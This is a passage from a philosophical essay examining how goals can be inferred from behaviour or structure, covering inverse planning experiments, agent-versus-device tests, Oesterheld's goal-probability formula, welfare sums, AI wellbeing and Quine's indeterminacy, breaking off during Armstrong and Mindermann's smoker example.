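Psychologists had already used the same reasoning to model how people work out one another's goals. Planning starts from a goal and produces actions, so they call the inference from actions back to a goal "inverse planning". In *Action understanding as inverse planning*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009) tested the idea with animated dots in simple mazes. In their model, a dot incurs a penalty for every step until it reaches its goal, so a rational dot takes the shortest path. The model allows dots to stray from that path, but less often when a parameter, β, is higher. A step that adds one unit to the expected total penalty is about 0.14 times as likely as the best step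 when β is 2, and 0.61 times as likely when β is 0.5. The model uses these probabilities to calculate how likely a path is under each goal.

In the first experiment, 16 people from MIT's volunteer pool watched 99 animations of dots moving on a grid 17 squares wide and 9 high. Three letters marked the possible goals, and a wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap. The instructions described the dots as intelligent aliens, each moving towards a goal. Each animation paused partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was.

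A whole path can be more informative than its latest step. In one animation, a dot went around the wall, although going through the gap would have been a shorter way to goal B. When its latest steps fitted A and B equally well, participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. They seem to have reasoned that a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap. This resembles the comparison between the controller and the other nine devices, because the evidence includes a path that was not taken.

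Baker and colleagues compared the ratings with four models. The first assumed a single fixed goal, the second allowed the goal to change, and the third allowed a stop on the way to the final goal. The fourth was a simple rule that the goal is probably whatever the dot has just moved towards. The changing-goal model correlated best with people's ratings, at 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. The simple rule reached 0.96, the model with stops 0.93 and the fixed-goal model 0.82. Most of the animations did not distinguish the models well, and the simple rule failed mainly where a dot's latest steps fitted two goals equally well but its whole path favoured one. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw longer paths and judged what the dot's goal had been at an earlier point. The changing-goal model reached 0.95 and the simple rule 0.91, but the two models that did not let the final goal change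 reached only 0.57 and 0.58.

The third experiment addressed the problem that anyone can explain a crooked path perfectly by supposing that the walker wanted to visit each spot along it. Baker and colleagues gave goals with a stop a lower prior probability, so a stop is worth adding only if it explains enough of the path. They showed 23 people dots that took up to four paths to the same final goal, and asked whether a dot starting somewhere new would go straight there or pass through a particular spot first. People increasingly expected the detour when earlier dots had gone far out of their way to pass through that spot from several directions. The predictions of the model with stops had a correlation of 0.96 with people's answers, compared with 0.54 for both the changing-goal model and the simple rule. The fixed-goal model did no better than chance, with a correlation of −0.03.

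These correlations show how well the models match people's judgements, but not whether the judgements are correct. The aliens were only dots, with no goals of their own. But in the first two experiments, Baker and colleagues chose each dot's path with a destination letter in mind, much as in Oesterheld's second statement.

Later researchers have made the imagined planner more realistic. *Acting as Inverse Inverse Planning* (2023) lists extensions to agents that reason about each other's minds. People often fail because they planned badly, so a planner that strays at random is a poor model of them. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020), Tan, Mann and colleagues therefore modelled agents that keep replanning as they go, and inferred the agents' plans along with their goals. Their program could identify a goal even from paths with failures and backtracking,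 and did so more accurately than the established methods they compared it with.

### Agent or device

The participants who watched the dots never had to decide whether the dots had goals, because they had been told in the instructions that they did. Oesterheld's formula has a similar gap. Its only alternative to a goal is "no preference", and if an indifferent chooser is equally likely to pick any structure, every orderly object looks deliberate.

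If each of the 1,000 cells in a block can be live or dead, an indifferent chooser would make them all live with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. The goal "these cells should all be live" has a likelihood close to 1, and if its description takes 60 digits, including the place and time, its prior weight is 2⁻⁶⁰. It beats "no preference" by a huge margin, so the formula attributes this goal to the block. A jumbled pattern of 1,000 cells avoids this problem, because a goal made to fit it needs roughly 1,000 more digits to spell out the pattern. The penalty for length works against complicated made-to-fit goals but not against simple ones, so the same problem would arise for a crystal. Oesterheld accepts that trivial agents with trivial preferences could dominate his comparisons, and he thinks the formula might therefore need to be revised or even discarded.

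What the formula lacks is a hypothesis on which ordinary physical processes produced the object without serving any goal. One repair would be to let the indifferent chooser pick each structure as often as such processes produce it, so that crystals would no longer be surprising. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, set up a comparison of this kind for behaviour. They calculate the probability that a system is an agent, which acts to achieve a goal, and the probability that it is a device, which merely responds to its inputs. Each has a prior of one half, so the posterior probability of "agent" is

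*P*(agent | behaviour) = *G* ÷ (*G* + *D*)

where *G* is the average probability of the behaviour over all the goals considered, and *D* is its average probability over all the devices considered.

They tested this on a triangle that moves in four directions around a walled grid containing four coloured balloons. Each agent they considered has one of the balloons as its goal. At each step, an agent makes a best move with probability 1 − ε and another move with probability ε, just as the chooser of the controller made a mistake with probability 0.09. Orseau and colleagues averaged the probability of a run of moves over every value of ε from 0 to 1, rather than guessing one value. This average is 1/11 for ten steps without a mistake and 1/110 for one particular ten-step run with a single mistake, before dividing the probability among equally good or equally bad moves. A device responds only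 to what is directly in front of it and its own last move. These combine into 24 possible situations, so there are 4²⁴, or more than 10¹⁴, different tables of responses, and devices can also deviate from their tables.

When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favoured "device" by more than 200 million to 1. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favoured "agent" by about 940 to 1. When it took a clumsy path to the blue balloon, using 66 steps where 36 would have been enough, they favoured "agent" by nearly 100,000 to 1. The clumsy path was stronger evidence for an agent than the direct one because the blue balloon was hard to reach, and few simple tables of responses would have led there. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the result was "agent" only if Orseau and colleagues allowed goals to change, as the changing-goal model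 of the dots does.

The results depend on which explanations are on the list. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, "device" received a probability of 0.92, although no device or agent explained its path well. "Device" was also the most probable explanation for a triangle that followed the walls. The list of goals contained only balloons, so it left out a goal that one might attribute to this triangle, avoiding walls.

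The heating controller is a borderline case. Orseau and colleagues discuss a thermostat and find "if temperature is below the command, start heating" about as simple as "make sure the temperature is close to the command". Describing a system by its goal has a clearer advantage for AlphaGo's policy network, the part of a Go-playing program that suggests moves. The network can play well by reacting to the current position, without looking ahead. A mechanical description of it would be mostly a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at the game of go" takes only a few words.

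If the devices include every possible program, one of them could take a goal and work out what an agent with that goal would do. Any agent can then also be described as a device, and that description is longer only by the fixed length of this program, which limits how strongly the calculation can ever favour "agent". Orseau and colleagues suggest replacing Solomonoff's prior with a "speed prior", which also counts the time a program takes to run. But this might favour agents too much, because the calculation counts the computing time of devices but not the time agents spend planning. As an example of a possible correction, they propose lowering the prior weight of a goal from 2^(−ℓ) to 2^(−2ℓ), though nothing in a system's behaviour shows how large the correction should be.

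In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) treat a mechanism and a goal as two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour of the same system, and deny that they are competing hypotheses. This is the more natural view of the controller, because it keeps the room warm by comparing two numbers and switching the boiler accordingly. If both descriptions are true, a probability of one half for each cannot mean that one of them is probably false. Orseau and colleagues can accept much of this, since they grant that every physical system can be described in either way and offer their figure as a subjective measure of how much sense it makes to call a system an agent.

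Their experiments used only small grids. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, propose a measure that is easier to compute. It is the probability of a system's behaviour if somebody picked a goal at random and nearly optimised for it, divided by the probability of that behaviour if somebody picked the behaviour at random. For the controller, with the single goal of holding 20°C, this ratio would be 0.91 ÷ 0.1 = 9.1. Xu and Rivera trained a program to estimate the ratio in 10,000 small artificial worlds, half with optimised behaviour and half with random behaviour. The best clue was whether a system had moves that left it where it was, which are more common in random behaviour. The measure indicates whether a system seems to be pursuing some goal, but not which one.

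### Limits of the full calculation

The controller calculation was easy because it covered only four goals and ten devices. The full version covers every possible utility function and every structure that could occupy the same cells, and Oesterheld concedes that it is incomputable. Solomonoff's prior requires the length of the shortest program for each goal. Finding that length would mean running all the shorter programs to see what they produce, but some of them never stop, and there is no general way to tell which. A faster computer would not help, though writing down any description of a goal gives an upper bound on the length of the shortest one. Applying the formula to the real world would also require complete information about every particle and a translation into our laws of physics. Oesterheld adds that the incomputability makes it hard even to check whether the formula has absurd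 consequences.

Calculating the likelihood requires a theory of rational choice, and philosophers disagree about what rational choice is. In a problem that Robert Nozick published in 1969, you can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has already put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Evidential decision theory recommends the option that would be the best news about what you will get, so it recommends taking only the closed box. Causal decision theory recommends the option with the best effects, which is taking both boxes, since your choice can't change what the predictor has already put in the closed one.

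Now suppose the structure is a robot that takes only the closed box, and the hypothesis is that it wants money. If the chooser must pick between this robot and one that takes both boxes, and the predictor has already filled the boxes, an evidential chooser picks this robot and a causal chooser picks the other. With an error rate of 0.09, the likelihood is 0.91 under evidential decision theory and 0.09 under causal decision theory, although the robot and the goal are the same.

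Such problems are rare, and both theories would choose the same heating controller. The word "approximately" matters more often. If a chooser who wants the room at 20°C found the right device only half the time, the likelihood of that goal would be 0.5 instead of 0.91, and its posterior would be 0.45 instead of 0.60. Baker and colleagues estimated how error-prone people assume a dot to be by fitting β to those people's ratings. The best-fitting value for the changing-goal model was 2 in the first experiment and 0.5 in the second. Oesterheld has no ratings to fit, because he wants the structure's own goal, not the goal people would attribute to it.

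He also calls the prior "ultimately subjective". Solomonoff's rule narrows the choice, but it relies on the length of a description, which depends on the programming language. Translating a program between any two general-purpose languages adds only a fixed length, so if a system keeps producing behaviour, enough data will outweigh the choice of language. Orseau and colleagues rely on this when they say that the bias of the prior quickly vanishes as the system's recorded behaviour gets longer. A structure is a single object at a single time, so once someone has recorded every cell, there is no more data to collect. Two people could agree on every physical fact about the controller and the nine devices that might have been there, and still give "hold 20°C" probabilities of 0.60 and 0.16 because only one of their languages has a word for temperature.

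## What the probability of a goal measures when no goal is the true one

A probability is normally the chance that something is true. If a forecaster gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.6, tomorrow's weather will show whether it rains. Oesterheld's formula gave the heating controller's goal of holding the room at 20°C a probability of 0.60, but nothing that happens tomorrow will show whether the controller "really" had that goal, because on his view only the structure exists, and the calculation has already used every cell of it. Oesterheld acknowledges that if true intentions do not exist, it is "still hard to know" what the probability is supposed to mean.

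He answers by equating intention with purpose. He treats "*u* is the goal of the structure" and "maximising *u* was the goal of an entity that chose the structure" as the same hypothesis. In ordinary speech, something can have a purpose without intentions, or intentions without a purpose. A corkscrew is for opening bottles but intends nothing, while the colleague has many intentions although nobody selected her for a purpose.

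Whether the equation gives 0.60 a meaning depends on who the entity is, which could be an actual maker or an imaginary one. If neither gives it a meaning, 0.60 might measure how well a false hypothesis fits, or the degree to which the controller has the goal. Oesterheld suggests the second reading when he introduces the probability as the degree to which a utility function is important to a structure.

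### The purpose of an actual maker

Suppose the entity is the fitter who put the controller on the wall. Then 0.60 is an ordinary probability, because there is a fact about whether she wanted the room at 20°C or something else, and we could ask her. This would not explain what an intention is, since it relies on hers.

Dennett's essay "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality", which Oesterheld refers to, contains a good test of this reading. An American soft-drink machine has a device that accepts quarters. A quarter puts the device into a certain state. Occasionally a worthless metal slug does too, and we count that as a mistake. Somebody then moves the machine to Panama, where people put in quarter-balboas. American mints struck these coins from the same stock as US quarters, so a standard machine responds to both in the same way. The device works as before, but now a quarter-balboa is the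 right coin and a US quarter counts as a slug.

Dennett thinks the device's purpose depends on how it got there. If the holder of the Panamanian Pepsi-Cola franchise selected it for its ability to detect balboas, it is detecting them correctly from the first coin. If the device arrived by mistake, its first acceptance of a balboa means nothing, though somebody may soon notice how useful it is and start using it to detect balboas.

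Oesterheld's formula gives "collect balboas" the same probability for the machine that the franchise holder selected and for one that a careless clerk shipped to the wrong country. This is because the device would be a good choice for someone who wanted balboas collected at that spot, whether or not anyone actually chose it. That would be acceptable in a guess by someone who didn't know the machine's history. But anyone who wanted to know its actual purpose would also check the shipping records, which the formula doesn't take into account.

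Most objects also have several makers who want different things. The engineer wanted a reliable coin detector, the manufacturer wanted sales, and the franchise holder wants to sell drinks. Even a single maker with a clear aim may fail to achieve it. Dennett imagines someone who tries to make a pocket watch and produces a useless one that happens to be a superb paperweight.

Living things raise a bigger problem, because the only candidate for their maker is natural selection. Dennett accepts it as the maker. In his view, natural selection "chose" hearts because they pump blood, not because of the sound they make, although it never represented this or any other reason. He compares us to a robot built by someone who wants to sleep until 2401. The robot's purpose is to protect the sleeper, but to do this it has to make its own plans, and another robot might persuade it to put a different project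 first. Our genes "built" us in a similar way, and what we want can differ from what would spread them, as when a couple uses contraception. If the colleague's goals were her maker's purposes, her wish for the post would matter only as a means of leaving descendants, which is not what a preference utilitarian means by satisfying her preferences.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor told Dennett that the vending machine was irrelevant to people, because artefacts get their meaning from their users, whereas people's thoughts have a meaning of their own. If he is right, Oesterheld's equation fails for people, whose preferences matter most to preference utilitarians. Dennett replies that our thoughts get their meaning from natural selection much as the machine's state gets its meaning from the franchise holder. He adds that when the evidence supports more than one account of what something is for, there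 is no further fact to find. His reply doesn't rescue the maker reading, because the maker would then be natural selection, which has no wants and left no record of any aims.

Dennett also suggests that we often do better to ignore a thing's design history and look at what it does well. The panda's "thumb" is an enlarged wrist bone, but it works so well as a thumb that its purpose is clear. Oesterheld's calculation takes much the same approach, since it depends on which goals the structure would be a good choice for.

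### The purpose of an imagined chooser

When he explains the likelihood, Oesterheld calls the chooser "hypothetical". The controller's goal is then whatever an imaginary person would have chosen it to achieve. The obvious objection is that this explains one intention by another. If the chooser is a physical being, she is a structure too, and we can ask what makes it true that *she* wants the room at 20°C. If the answer is that someone might have chosen her for that purpose, the same question arises about that chooser, and so on without end.

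Oesterheld can reply that the chooser is only a formula. For the goal "hold 20°C", it assigns a probability of 0.91 to one device and 0.01 to each of the other nine, and it contains no wish or plan. We could drop the word "chooser" and call it a function that turns a utility function into a ranking of structures, with some allowance for error. The question of what the chooser truly wants does not arise, because whoever writes the formula stipulates what the chooser wants.

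This reply does stop the regress, but it doesn't tell us what the resulting probability is a probability of. We can give it a literal meaning by imagining a crowd of fitters in the proportions that the prior requires:

| What the fitters want | Number of fitters | Number who pick this device |
|---|---|---|
| Hold 20°C | 12,800 | 11,648 |
| Raise entropy | 25,600 | 2,560 |
| Nothing in particular | 51,200 | 5,120 |
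| Exactly this device here | 100 | 100 |

Of the 19,428 fitters who pick this device, 60% want the room at 20°C. That figure is definite, but it describes a group we made up. A group with different proportions would give a different figure, and we can't determine from the controller which group to imagine.

The supposed equivalence also fails if taken literally. Nobody chose a particular pebble on a beach, so "maximising *u* was the goal of an entity that chose it" is false for every *u*. If that statement means the same as "*u* is the pebble's goal", every goal should have probability zero, including the constant utility functions that express no preference. But Oesterheld's probabilities add up to 1 for every structure, so he must mean something like "*if* an entity had chosen it, maximising *u* would have been the goal".

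Another difficulty is that a thing can serve a purpose very well without sharing it. A dairy cow turns grass into milk better than almost any other animal. Someone who wanted milk for people would be likely to choose her, so this goal should have a high likelihood, and it is short to describe, so it should also have a high prior. Yet if the farmer poured the milk away, the cow would do nothing about it. Her behaviour makes much better sense if she wants grass, company and safety from dogs. Oesterheld's thought experiment, in which we put an odd organism into various environments to see what it does, may not exclude the milk goal, because a cow gives milk in many environments. The cow's failure to correct for obstacles to the goal is evidence against it, but a formula that ranks structures only by their suitability for a goal can leave this evidence out.

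So appealing to an imagined chooser is not circular, but the case for equating the chooser's goal with a thing's intention is weaker than it first appeared. The chooser's goal measures what the thing is good for. For the controller, that is close to a goal, because it is good for keeping rooms warm only through correcting the temperature. This is much less true of the cow.

### The least wrong of several false hypotheses

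Perhaps it doesn't matter that no goal is the true one, because scientists often give probabilities to hypotheses they know to be false. *New Semantics for Bayesian Inference* (Vassend, 2018) discusses a formula that relates the lowest air pressure in a tropical storm to its highest wind speed. The formula relies on physically impossible simplifications, so meteorologists know before collecting any data that no version of it is exactly right. They still use Bayes' theorem to compare the versions.

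Strictly speaking, this breaks the rules of probability. If our background knowledge implies that a hypothesis is false, the hypothesis must have a probability of 0, and no evidence can raise that probability. Oesterheld has the same problem if he is certain that no utility function is the actual one.

The method is still useful when the hypotheses are false. Suppose one hypothesis about the colleague implies that she praises speakers with probability 0.9, and another implies 0.3. Both are false, because she praises each speaker independently with probability 0.7. If she praises 7 speakers out of 10, the data favour the first hypothesis by about 6 to 1. If she praises 70 out of 100, they favour it by more than 100 million to 1, and we would become practically certain of a false hypothesis.

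The hypothesis that wins is the one with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. If *p*(*y*) is the true probability of an outcome *y*, and *q*(*y*) is its probability according to the hypothesis, this divergence is

*D* = Σ *p*(*y*) × ln[*p*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*)]

where the sum covers all possible outcomes and ln is the natural logarithm. For the hypothesis of 0.9, *D* is 0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.9) + 0.3 × ln(0.3 ÷ 0.1), or about 0.15. For the hypothesis of 0.3, it is about 0.34. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the general result for a list of separate hypotheses. As the data grow, the posterior concentrates on the hypothesis with the smallest divergence, provided that there is only one such hypothesis, all the divergences are finite, and every hypothesis started with some probability. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics*,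 proved a version for much richer sets of hypotheses, and Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, used examples to show that such results need more assumptions than one might expect.

The "closest" hypothesis in this sense may not be the one whose number is nearest to the observed frequency. If the colleague praised 62 speakers out of 100, most people would say that 0.9 was closer than 0.3. But the data would favour 0.3 by about 340 to 1, because each silence counts strongly against a hypothesis that makes silence very unlikely.

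Oesterheld can't rely on this convergence, because he has one structure at one time instead of a growing pile of data. It is also unclear what his hypotheses would converge on. For the storms, there is a true relation between pressure and wind. For a structure, the corresponding truth would be how often the process that made it, such as a factory or natural selection, produces each possible structure. The "closest" goal would then be the one whose imaginary chooser best imitates that process, so the answer would again depend on the object's history.

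Vassend proposes changing what the probability of a hypothesis means. It could be the probability that the hypothesis is the closest to the truth of those on the list or, following a suggestion by Jan Sprenger, the probability that it would be true if one of those on the list were true. Vassend argues that these are equivalent, because any ranking of hypotheses by closeness to the truth yields a ranking of possible worlds by similarity to ours, and vice versa. Niiniluoto (2021) agrees with the basic idea but thinks the technical details need correction.

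Vassend objects to keeping the usual meaning of probability and applying it to the statement "'hold 20°C' is the best hypothesis on the list". This may seem simpler, since the statement could well be true, but a statement of this kind makes no predictions. "Hold 20°C" implies a probability of 0.91 for finding this device in the slot, whereas we can't apply Bayes' theorem to the claim that it is the best of four hypotheses, because that claim implies no such probability.

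On either of his readings, the probability depends on what we want it for. Suppose we approximate the relation between pressure and wind by a straight line. If we are designing a building to survive storms, the best line has the smallest maximum error, and what we know about storms may rule out steep lines. If we cared only about a line's smallest error, any line that crossed the true curve would be perfect, and a steep line would probably cross it. Similarly, an engineer who repairs controllers and a tenant who wants a warm bedroom might reasonably disagree about which false goal is closest to the truth about the device.

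The closeness reading doesn't fit Oesterheld's formula, because it still treats the probability as uncertainty about a fact. Someone who knew every physical fact about the controller, and had decided how to measure closeness, could work out which of the four goals was closest. Barring ties, she would give that goal a probability of 1 and the others 0, but Oesterheld's formula would still give her 0.60. The supposition that one of the choosers picked the device suits the formula better, since it describes the crowd of fitters. But Vassend says we should consider the possible world most similar to ours in which the supposition is true. Since a real fitter probably did install the controller to keep the room at 20°C, the figure should then be close to 1, not 0.60.

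In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2010) go further. They say that every model in use in the social sciences is false, and that statisticians should fit a model, check its implications against the data, and change it when it fails, rather than compute the probability of each model. In their own work on income and voting in the American states, their first model let some states lean more Republican than others but assumed that income affected votes equally everywhere. Graphs showed that it fitted badly, so they let the effect of income vary too, and found that rich and poor voters differ much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never calculated the probability that either model was true. In a reply to commentators, they add that they tend not to trust such probabilities.

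They compare Bayesian software to an agent who works for a scientist but does not share the scientist's doubts. The software assigns probability 1 to the claim that one of the hypotheses on its list is exactly right, and can only shift probability among those hypotheses. Suppose the controller lets the room cool to 16°C at night. None of the four goals mentions the time of day, and calculating their posteriors would not reveal the omission. An engineer who compared "hold 20°C" with a week of temperature records would see it at once and change the goal to "20°C by day and 16°C by night".

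This is a sensible way to use goals as hypotheses, and it doesn't require a true goal. The engineer can learn what the boiler will do tonight without deciding what 0.60 means. But it wouldn't be enough for Oesterheld, who needs the probabilities themselves because he uses them to add up welfare.

### Having a goal to a degree

The remaining possibility is that 0.60 measures the degree to which the controller has the goal, as a paint can be 60% blue. This fits the view that no single goal is the true one. But a controller that partly has each of two goals can behave differently from one that has only one of them, even if we don't know which.

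Suppose the colleague can praise you publicly, send you detailed private notes on your talk, or have a friendly chat with you about it. The invented utilities below show how well each option would serve two possible goals, and how the options would rank for someone who weighted the goals 0.6 and 0.4.

| | Win your vote | Encourage you | Both, weighted 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public praise | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
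| Private notes | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Friendly chat | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

If she has only one of these goals, she will either praise you publicly or send you notes. If we are 60% sure that she is after your vote, we should expect public praise with probability 0.6, notes with probability 0.4, and almost never a chat. If she instead has both goals, weighted 60 to 40, she will choose the chat.

The weighted combination is therefore itself a utility function. Oesterheld's formula covers every possible utility function, so this one has its own prior, likelihood and posterior. If we also read the posteriors of the two simple goals as the degrees to which she has them, we represent her mixed motives twice, and the two representations may be inconsistent.

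Oesterheld treats the goals as mutually exclusive. If he had followed his comparison with a patient who has several diseases, each goal would have a separate probability, and these would not have to add up to 1. Exclusivity is a natural assumption about rival hypotheses but a strange one about degrees, because a person can be wholly committed to both her children and her work.

The degree to which a system has a goal should also depend on the system itself. The posterior for "hold 20°C" rises from 0.60 to 0.93 if a hundred devices could have filled the slot instead of ten. The controller is the same in both cases, and it would be odd if it had the goal more fully because ninety more useless devices were available. The rise is reasonable if the probability expresses how strong the evidence is, but a degree of having a goal would not be a measure of evidence.

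Yet Oesterheld comes close to using the number as a degree when he defines the welfare of a structure as

*U* = Σ *P*(*u* | *str*) × *u*(*h*)

where *h* is the history of the world and the sum covers all utility functions. Suppose each of the controller's four goals has a utility of 1 if the history satisfies it and 0 if it does not. Compare a history in which the controller goes on holding the room at 20°C with one in which somebody switches it off. The other three goals fare equally well in both, if we assume that entropy rises about as much either way. Keeping the controller on therefore adds 0.60 × 1 = 0.60 to its welfare.

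If one goal were the true one, 0.60 would be an average. The controller would gain either 1 or nothing, and we wouldn't know which. Oesterheld recognises no actual utility, so he calls the expected utility "as actual as possible". On his view, the controller gains exactly 0.60.

Someone who only wants the largest expected total will make the same choice either way, but other people may not. If 1,000 identical controllers in identical rooms each have one definite goal, they presumably all have the same one, so keeping them on adds either 1,000 or nothing. A cautious person might prefer a guaranteed benefit of 500 elsewhere, or might give something up to learn more about the controllers first. If each controller instead has the goal to degree 0.60, keeping them on adds 600 for certain, so a cautious person has no reason to prefer the 500 and nothing more to find out.

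### Moral objections to the welfare sum

It is hard to believe that 1,000 heating controllers matter at all. Suppose we also score the colleague's goals from 0 to 1 and are certain that she wants the post. Getting it adds 1 to her welfare, while keeping two controllers on adds 1.20, so they would outweigh her. Other scales are possible, and Oesterheld leaves open how to compare utilities between individuals. But he also counts every structure again at each time step, so a controller that lasts for decades would keep adding to the total.

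Brian Tomasik accepts part of this conclusion. His *Do Video-Game Characters Matter Morally?* argues that simple agents, such as computer-controlled game characters, differ from animals only in degree. Both emerge from many simple physical operations, and the main difference is that animals think and feel in more complex ways. He concludes that if we care a lot about animals, we may care "a tiny bit" about the more elaborate characters.

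Tomasik's reply makes the objection less alarming, but Oesterheld's sum can't use it without modification, because nothing in the formula makes complex agents count for more, and the prior favours simple goals. Another formal version of utilitarianism, which Oesterheld mentions, gives each agent's utility a weight. If the controller had a weight of one millionth and the colleague a weight of 1, it would take nearly 1.7 million controllers to match her. But choosing these weights would be a moral decision. Tomasik also describes his aim as exploring the idea of trivial amounts of *sentience* in simple systems, so his case for concern does not rest on goals alone.

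One might instead look for a threshold below which nothing counts. *Desire homuncularism* connects welfare with "real caring". A system that really cares about something plausibly has interests and a "proto-welfare", while one indifferent to its own goals is more like a tool. On this view, caring requires a purpose beyond the function of a hammer or a thermostat, so the heating controller would contribute nothing. This agrees with most people's judgement, but we could not then tell from a probability of 0.60 for a goal whether anything matters to the system.

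Another objection is that welfare would depend on the observer. In a programming language without a word for temperature, the probability of "hold 20°C" fell to about 0.16. Keeping the controller on would then add about 0.16 to its welfare instead of 0.60, although neither the controller nor the room has changed. The result is worse for the colleague, because how much she benefits from getting the post should not depend on whose language we use to describe her goals.

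Oesterheld accepts that his moral principle varies with the probability distributions we put into it. One could defend this by saying that he offers a family of moral theories, and that anyone who adopts one has to choose a prior and stick to it. The choice would then be partly about whose interests to count and how much. Vassend shows that purposes can legitimately influence the probabilities of false hypotheses, but in his examples the purpose is something like a safe building, which we can state separately from the probabilities. In Oesterheld's principle, the prior is supposed to help us discover what is good for others, and if we choose it according to what we think should count, it can't also be an independent source of that information.

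Many people would object more simply that nothing can be good or bad for something that feels nothing. On this view, switching off an unconscious controller does not harm it, whatever its goals are. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) challenges the assumption behind this objection. It discusses "language agents", which combine a language model with files that record observations, plans and aims. In 2023, Park and colleagues put several of these agents in a simulated town. One agent, whose description included the aim of planning a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like, and used their answers in its plans.

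Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this agent has desires according to most leading theories. On one of them, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, a definition that doesn't mention feelings. If it is good for an agent to get what it desires, as a major theory of wellbeing holds, then a successful party would be good for this agent whether or not it is conscious. They do not claim to have proved this, but they think our uncertainty should already change how we treat such systems.

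The argument must exclude trivial cases, because otherwise a thermometer might have desires too. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini cite Dennett's answer that something has beliefs and desires only if treating it as having them explains its behaviour *better* than treating it as a physical system or an artefact. The party planner meets this condition because little besides the party unifies its long series of conversations, whereas the heating controller's manual explains its behaviour just as well. Oesterheld's formula doesn't include this test.

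The crucial step is from desire to welfare. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini point out that if aliens arrived, we could know that they had desires while still being unsure whether they were conscious. This is plausible, and it suggests that desire does not require consciousness. But someone who thinks welfare requires consciousness can agree that the aliens have desires and still say that satisfying those desires benefits them only if they can feel. On some theories, desire itself also involves feeling. According to the hedonic theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be the case, so the unconscious party planner would desire nothing.

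Mogensen argues in *Once More, Without Feeling* that autonomy can give something moral standing even if nothing is good or bad for it, though he notes that on some plausible views autonomy requires consciousness. If he is right, an unconscious system could deserve respect without having any welfare to include in Oesterheld's sum.

Requiring consciousness would remove the controllers from the sum, but it would not settle what the probabilities mean for those who remain. The colleague is conscious, and something is certainly good for her. To calculate how much the post would benefit her, Oesterheld would still have to multiply by the probability that she wants it, and that probability would depend on the prior and on which other structures could have been in her place.

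## How far evidence can settle which goal a system has

If you can't tell whether the colleague praised you to win your vote, you may have seen too little of her, and another month of watching her might settle the question. Indeterminacy is a more serious problem. A question is indeterminate if no fact would settle it, and in that case even someone who knew everything about the colleague would have no answer. W. V. O. Quine's argument about translation is the best-known attempt to show that a question that looks merely hard is indeterminate.

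### Quine's rabbit

Quine imagined a translator among people whose language she doesn't know at all. A rabbit runs past, and a native speaker says "Gavagai". She guesses that this means "rabbit" and tests the guess by pointing at other animals and asking "Gavagai?" The speaker agrees when she points at a rabbit and disagrees when she points at an owl. But wherever there is a rabbit there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, such as an ear, so his answers fit "undetached rabbit part" equally well. She could point to a rabbit's ear and then its foot, and ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one. A "yes" would favour "rabbit" if the words she translates as "is the same as" do mean that. But Quine argued that they might mean "is part of the same rabbit as", and then a "yes" fits both translations.

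The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* explains why Quine concluded that there is no fact about which translation is correct, rather than that the translator needs more evidence. He held that physical facts must fix any facts about meaning, as the motion of molecules fixes the temperature. He also thought that the only relevant physical facts are about what speakers are disposed to say in observable circumstances, and those facts fit both translations.

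Noam Chomsky objected that any body of evidence fits more than one theory, in physics as much as in linguistics, and that nobody concludes from this that there are no facts about tables and trees. Quine replied that translation has an additional problem. Once we adopt one of the physical theories that fit the evidence, the facts about tables and trees are settled, but two translators who both accept that theory can still translate the native speaker's sentences in incompatible ways.

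An inner-state realist can answer that Quine left out the speaker's brain, which might process rabbits and rabbit parts differently. Davidson accepted much of Quine's argument but drew a milder conclusion. He thought that rival interpretations of a speaker could describe the same facts, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same real temperature. In one of his examples, someone calls emeralds "blue". We can explain this equally well by an odd meaning, that she uses "blue" to mean green, or by an odd belief, that emeralds are blue. Goals raise a similar difficulty, because an odd goal and an odd way of pursuing goals can explain the same behaviour.

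### A smoker who says he wants to quit

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, formalize this difficulty. They explain a person's behaviour using a reward function *R* and a planner *p*. The reward function is like a utility function, but it scores each action in each situation instead of whole histories. The planner is the rule, rational or not, that turns a reward function into behaviour. The person's policy *π* is what he would do in every situation, and a planner and reward function fit the policy if *p*(*R*) = *π*.

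Their first theorem is that for any policy *π* and any reward function, some planner produces *π* from that reward function. The one-line proof uses the planner that ignores the reward function and always produces *π*. This planner yields the observed behaviour whatever the person's goals are, so if we allow every planner, behaviour does not rule out any goal.

Consider a man who accepts a cigarette whenever a friend offers one, and who tells his doctor that he wants to quit. Three very simple pairs fit everything he does:

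| Reading | Score for what he does | Score for anything else | How he chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| He rationally wants to act as he does | 1 | 0 | Highest score |
| He wants not to, and chooses perversely | −1 | 0 | Lowest score |
| He wants nothing and follows a fixed rule | 0 | 0 | Ignores the scores |

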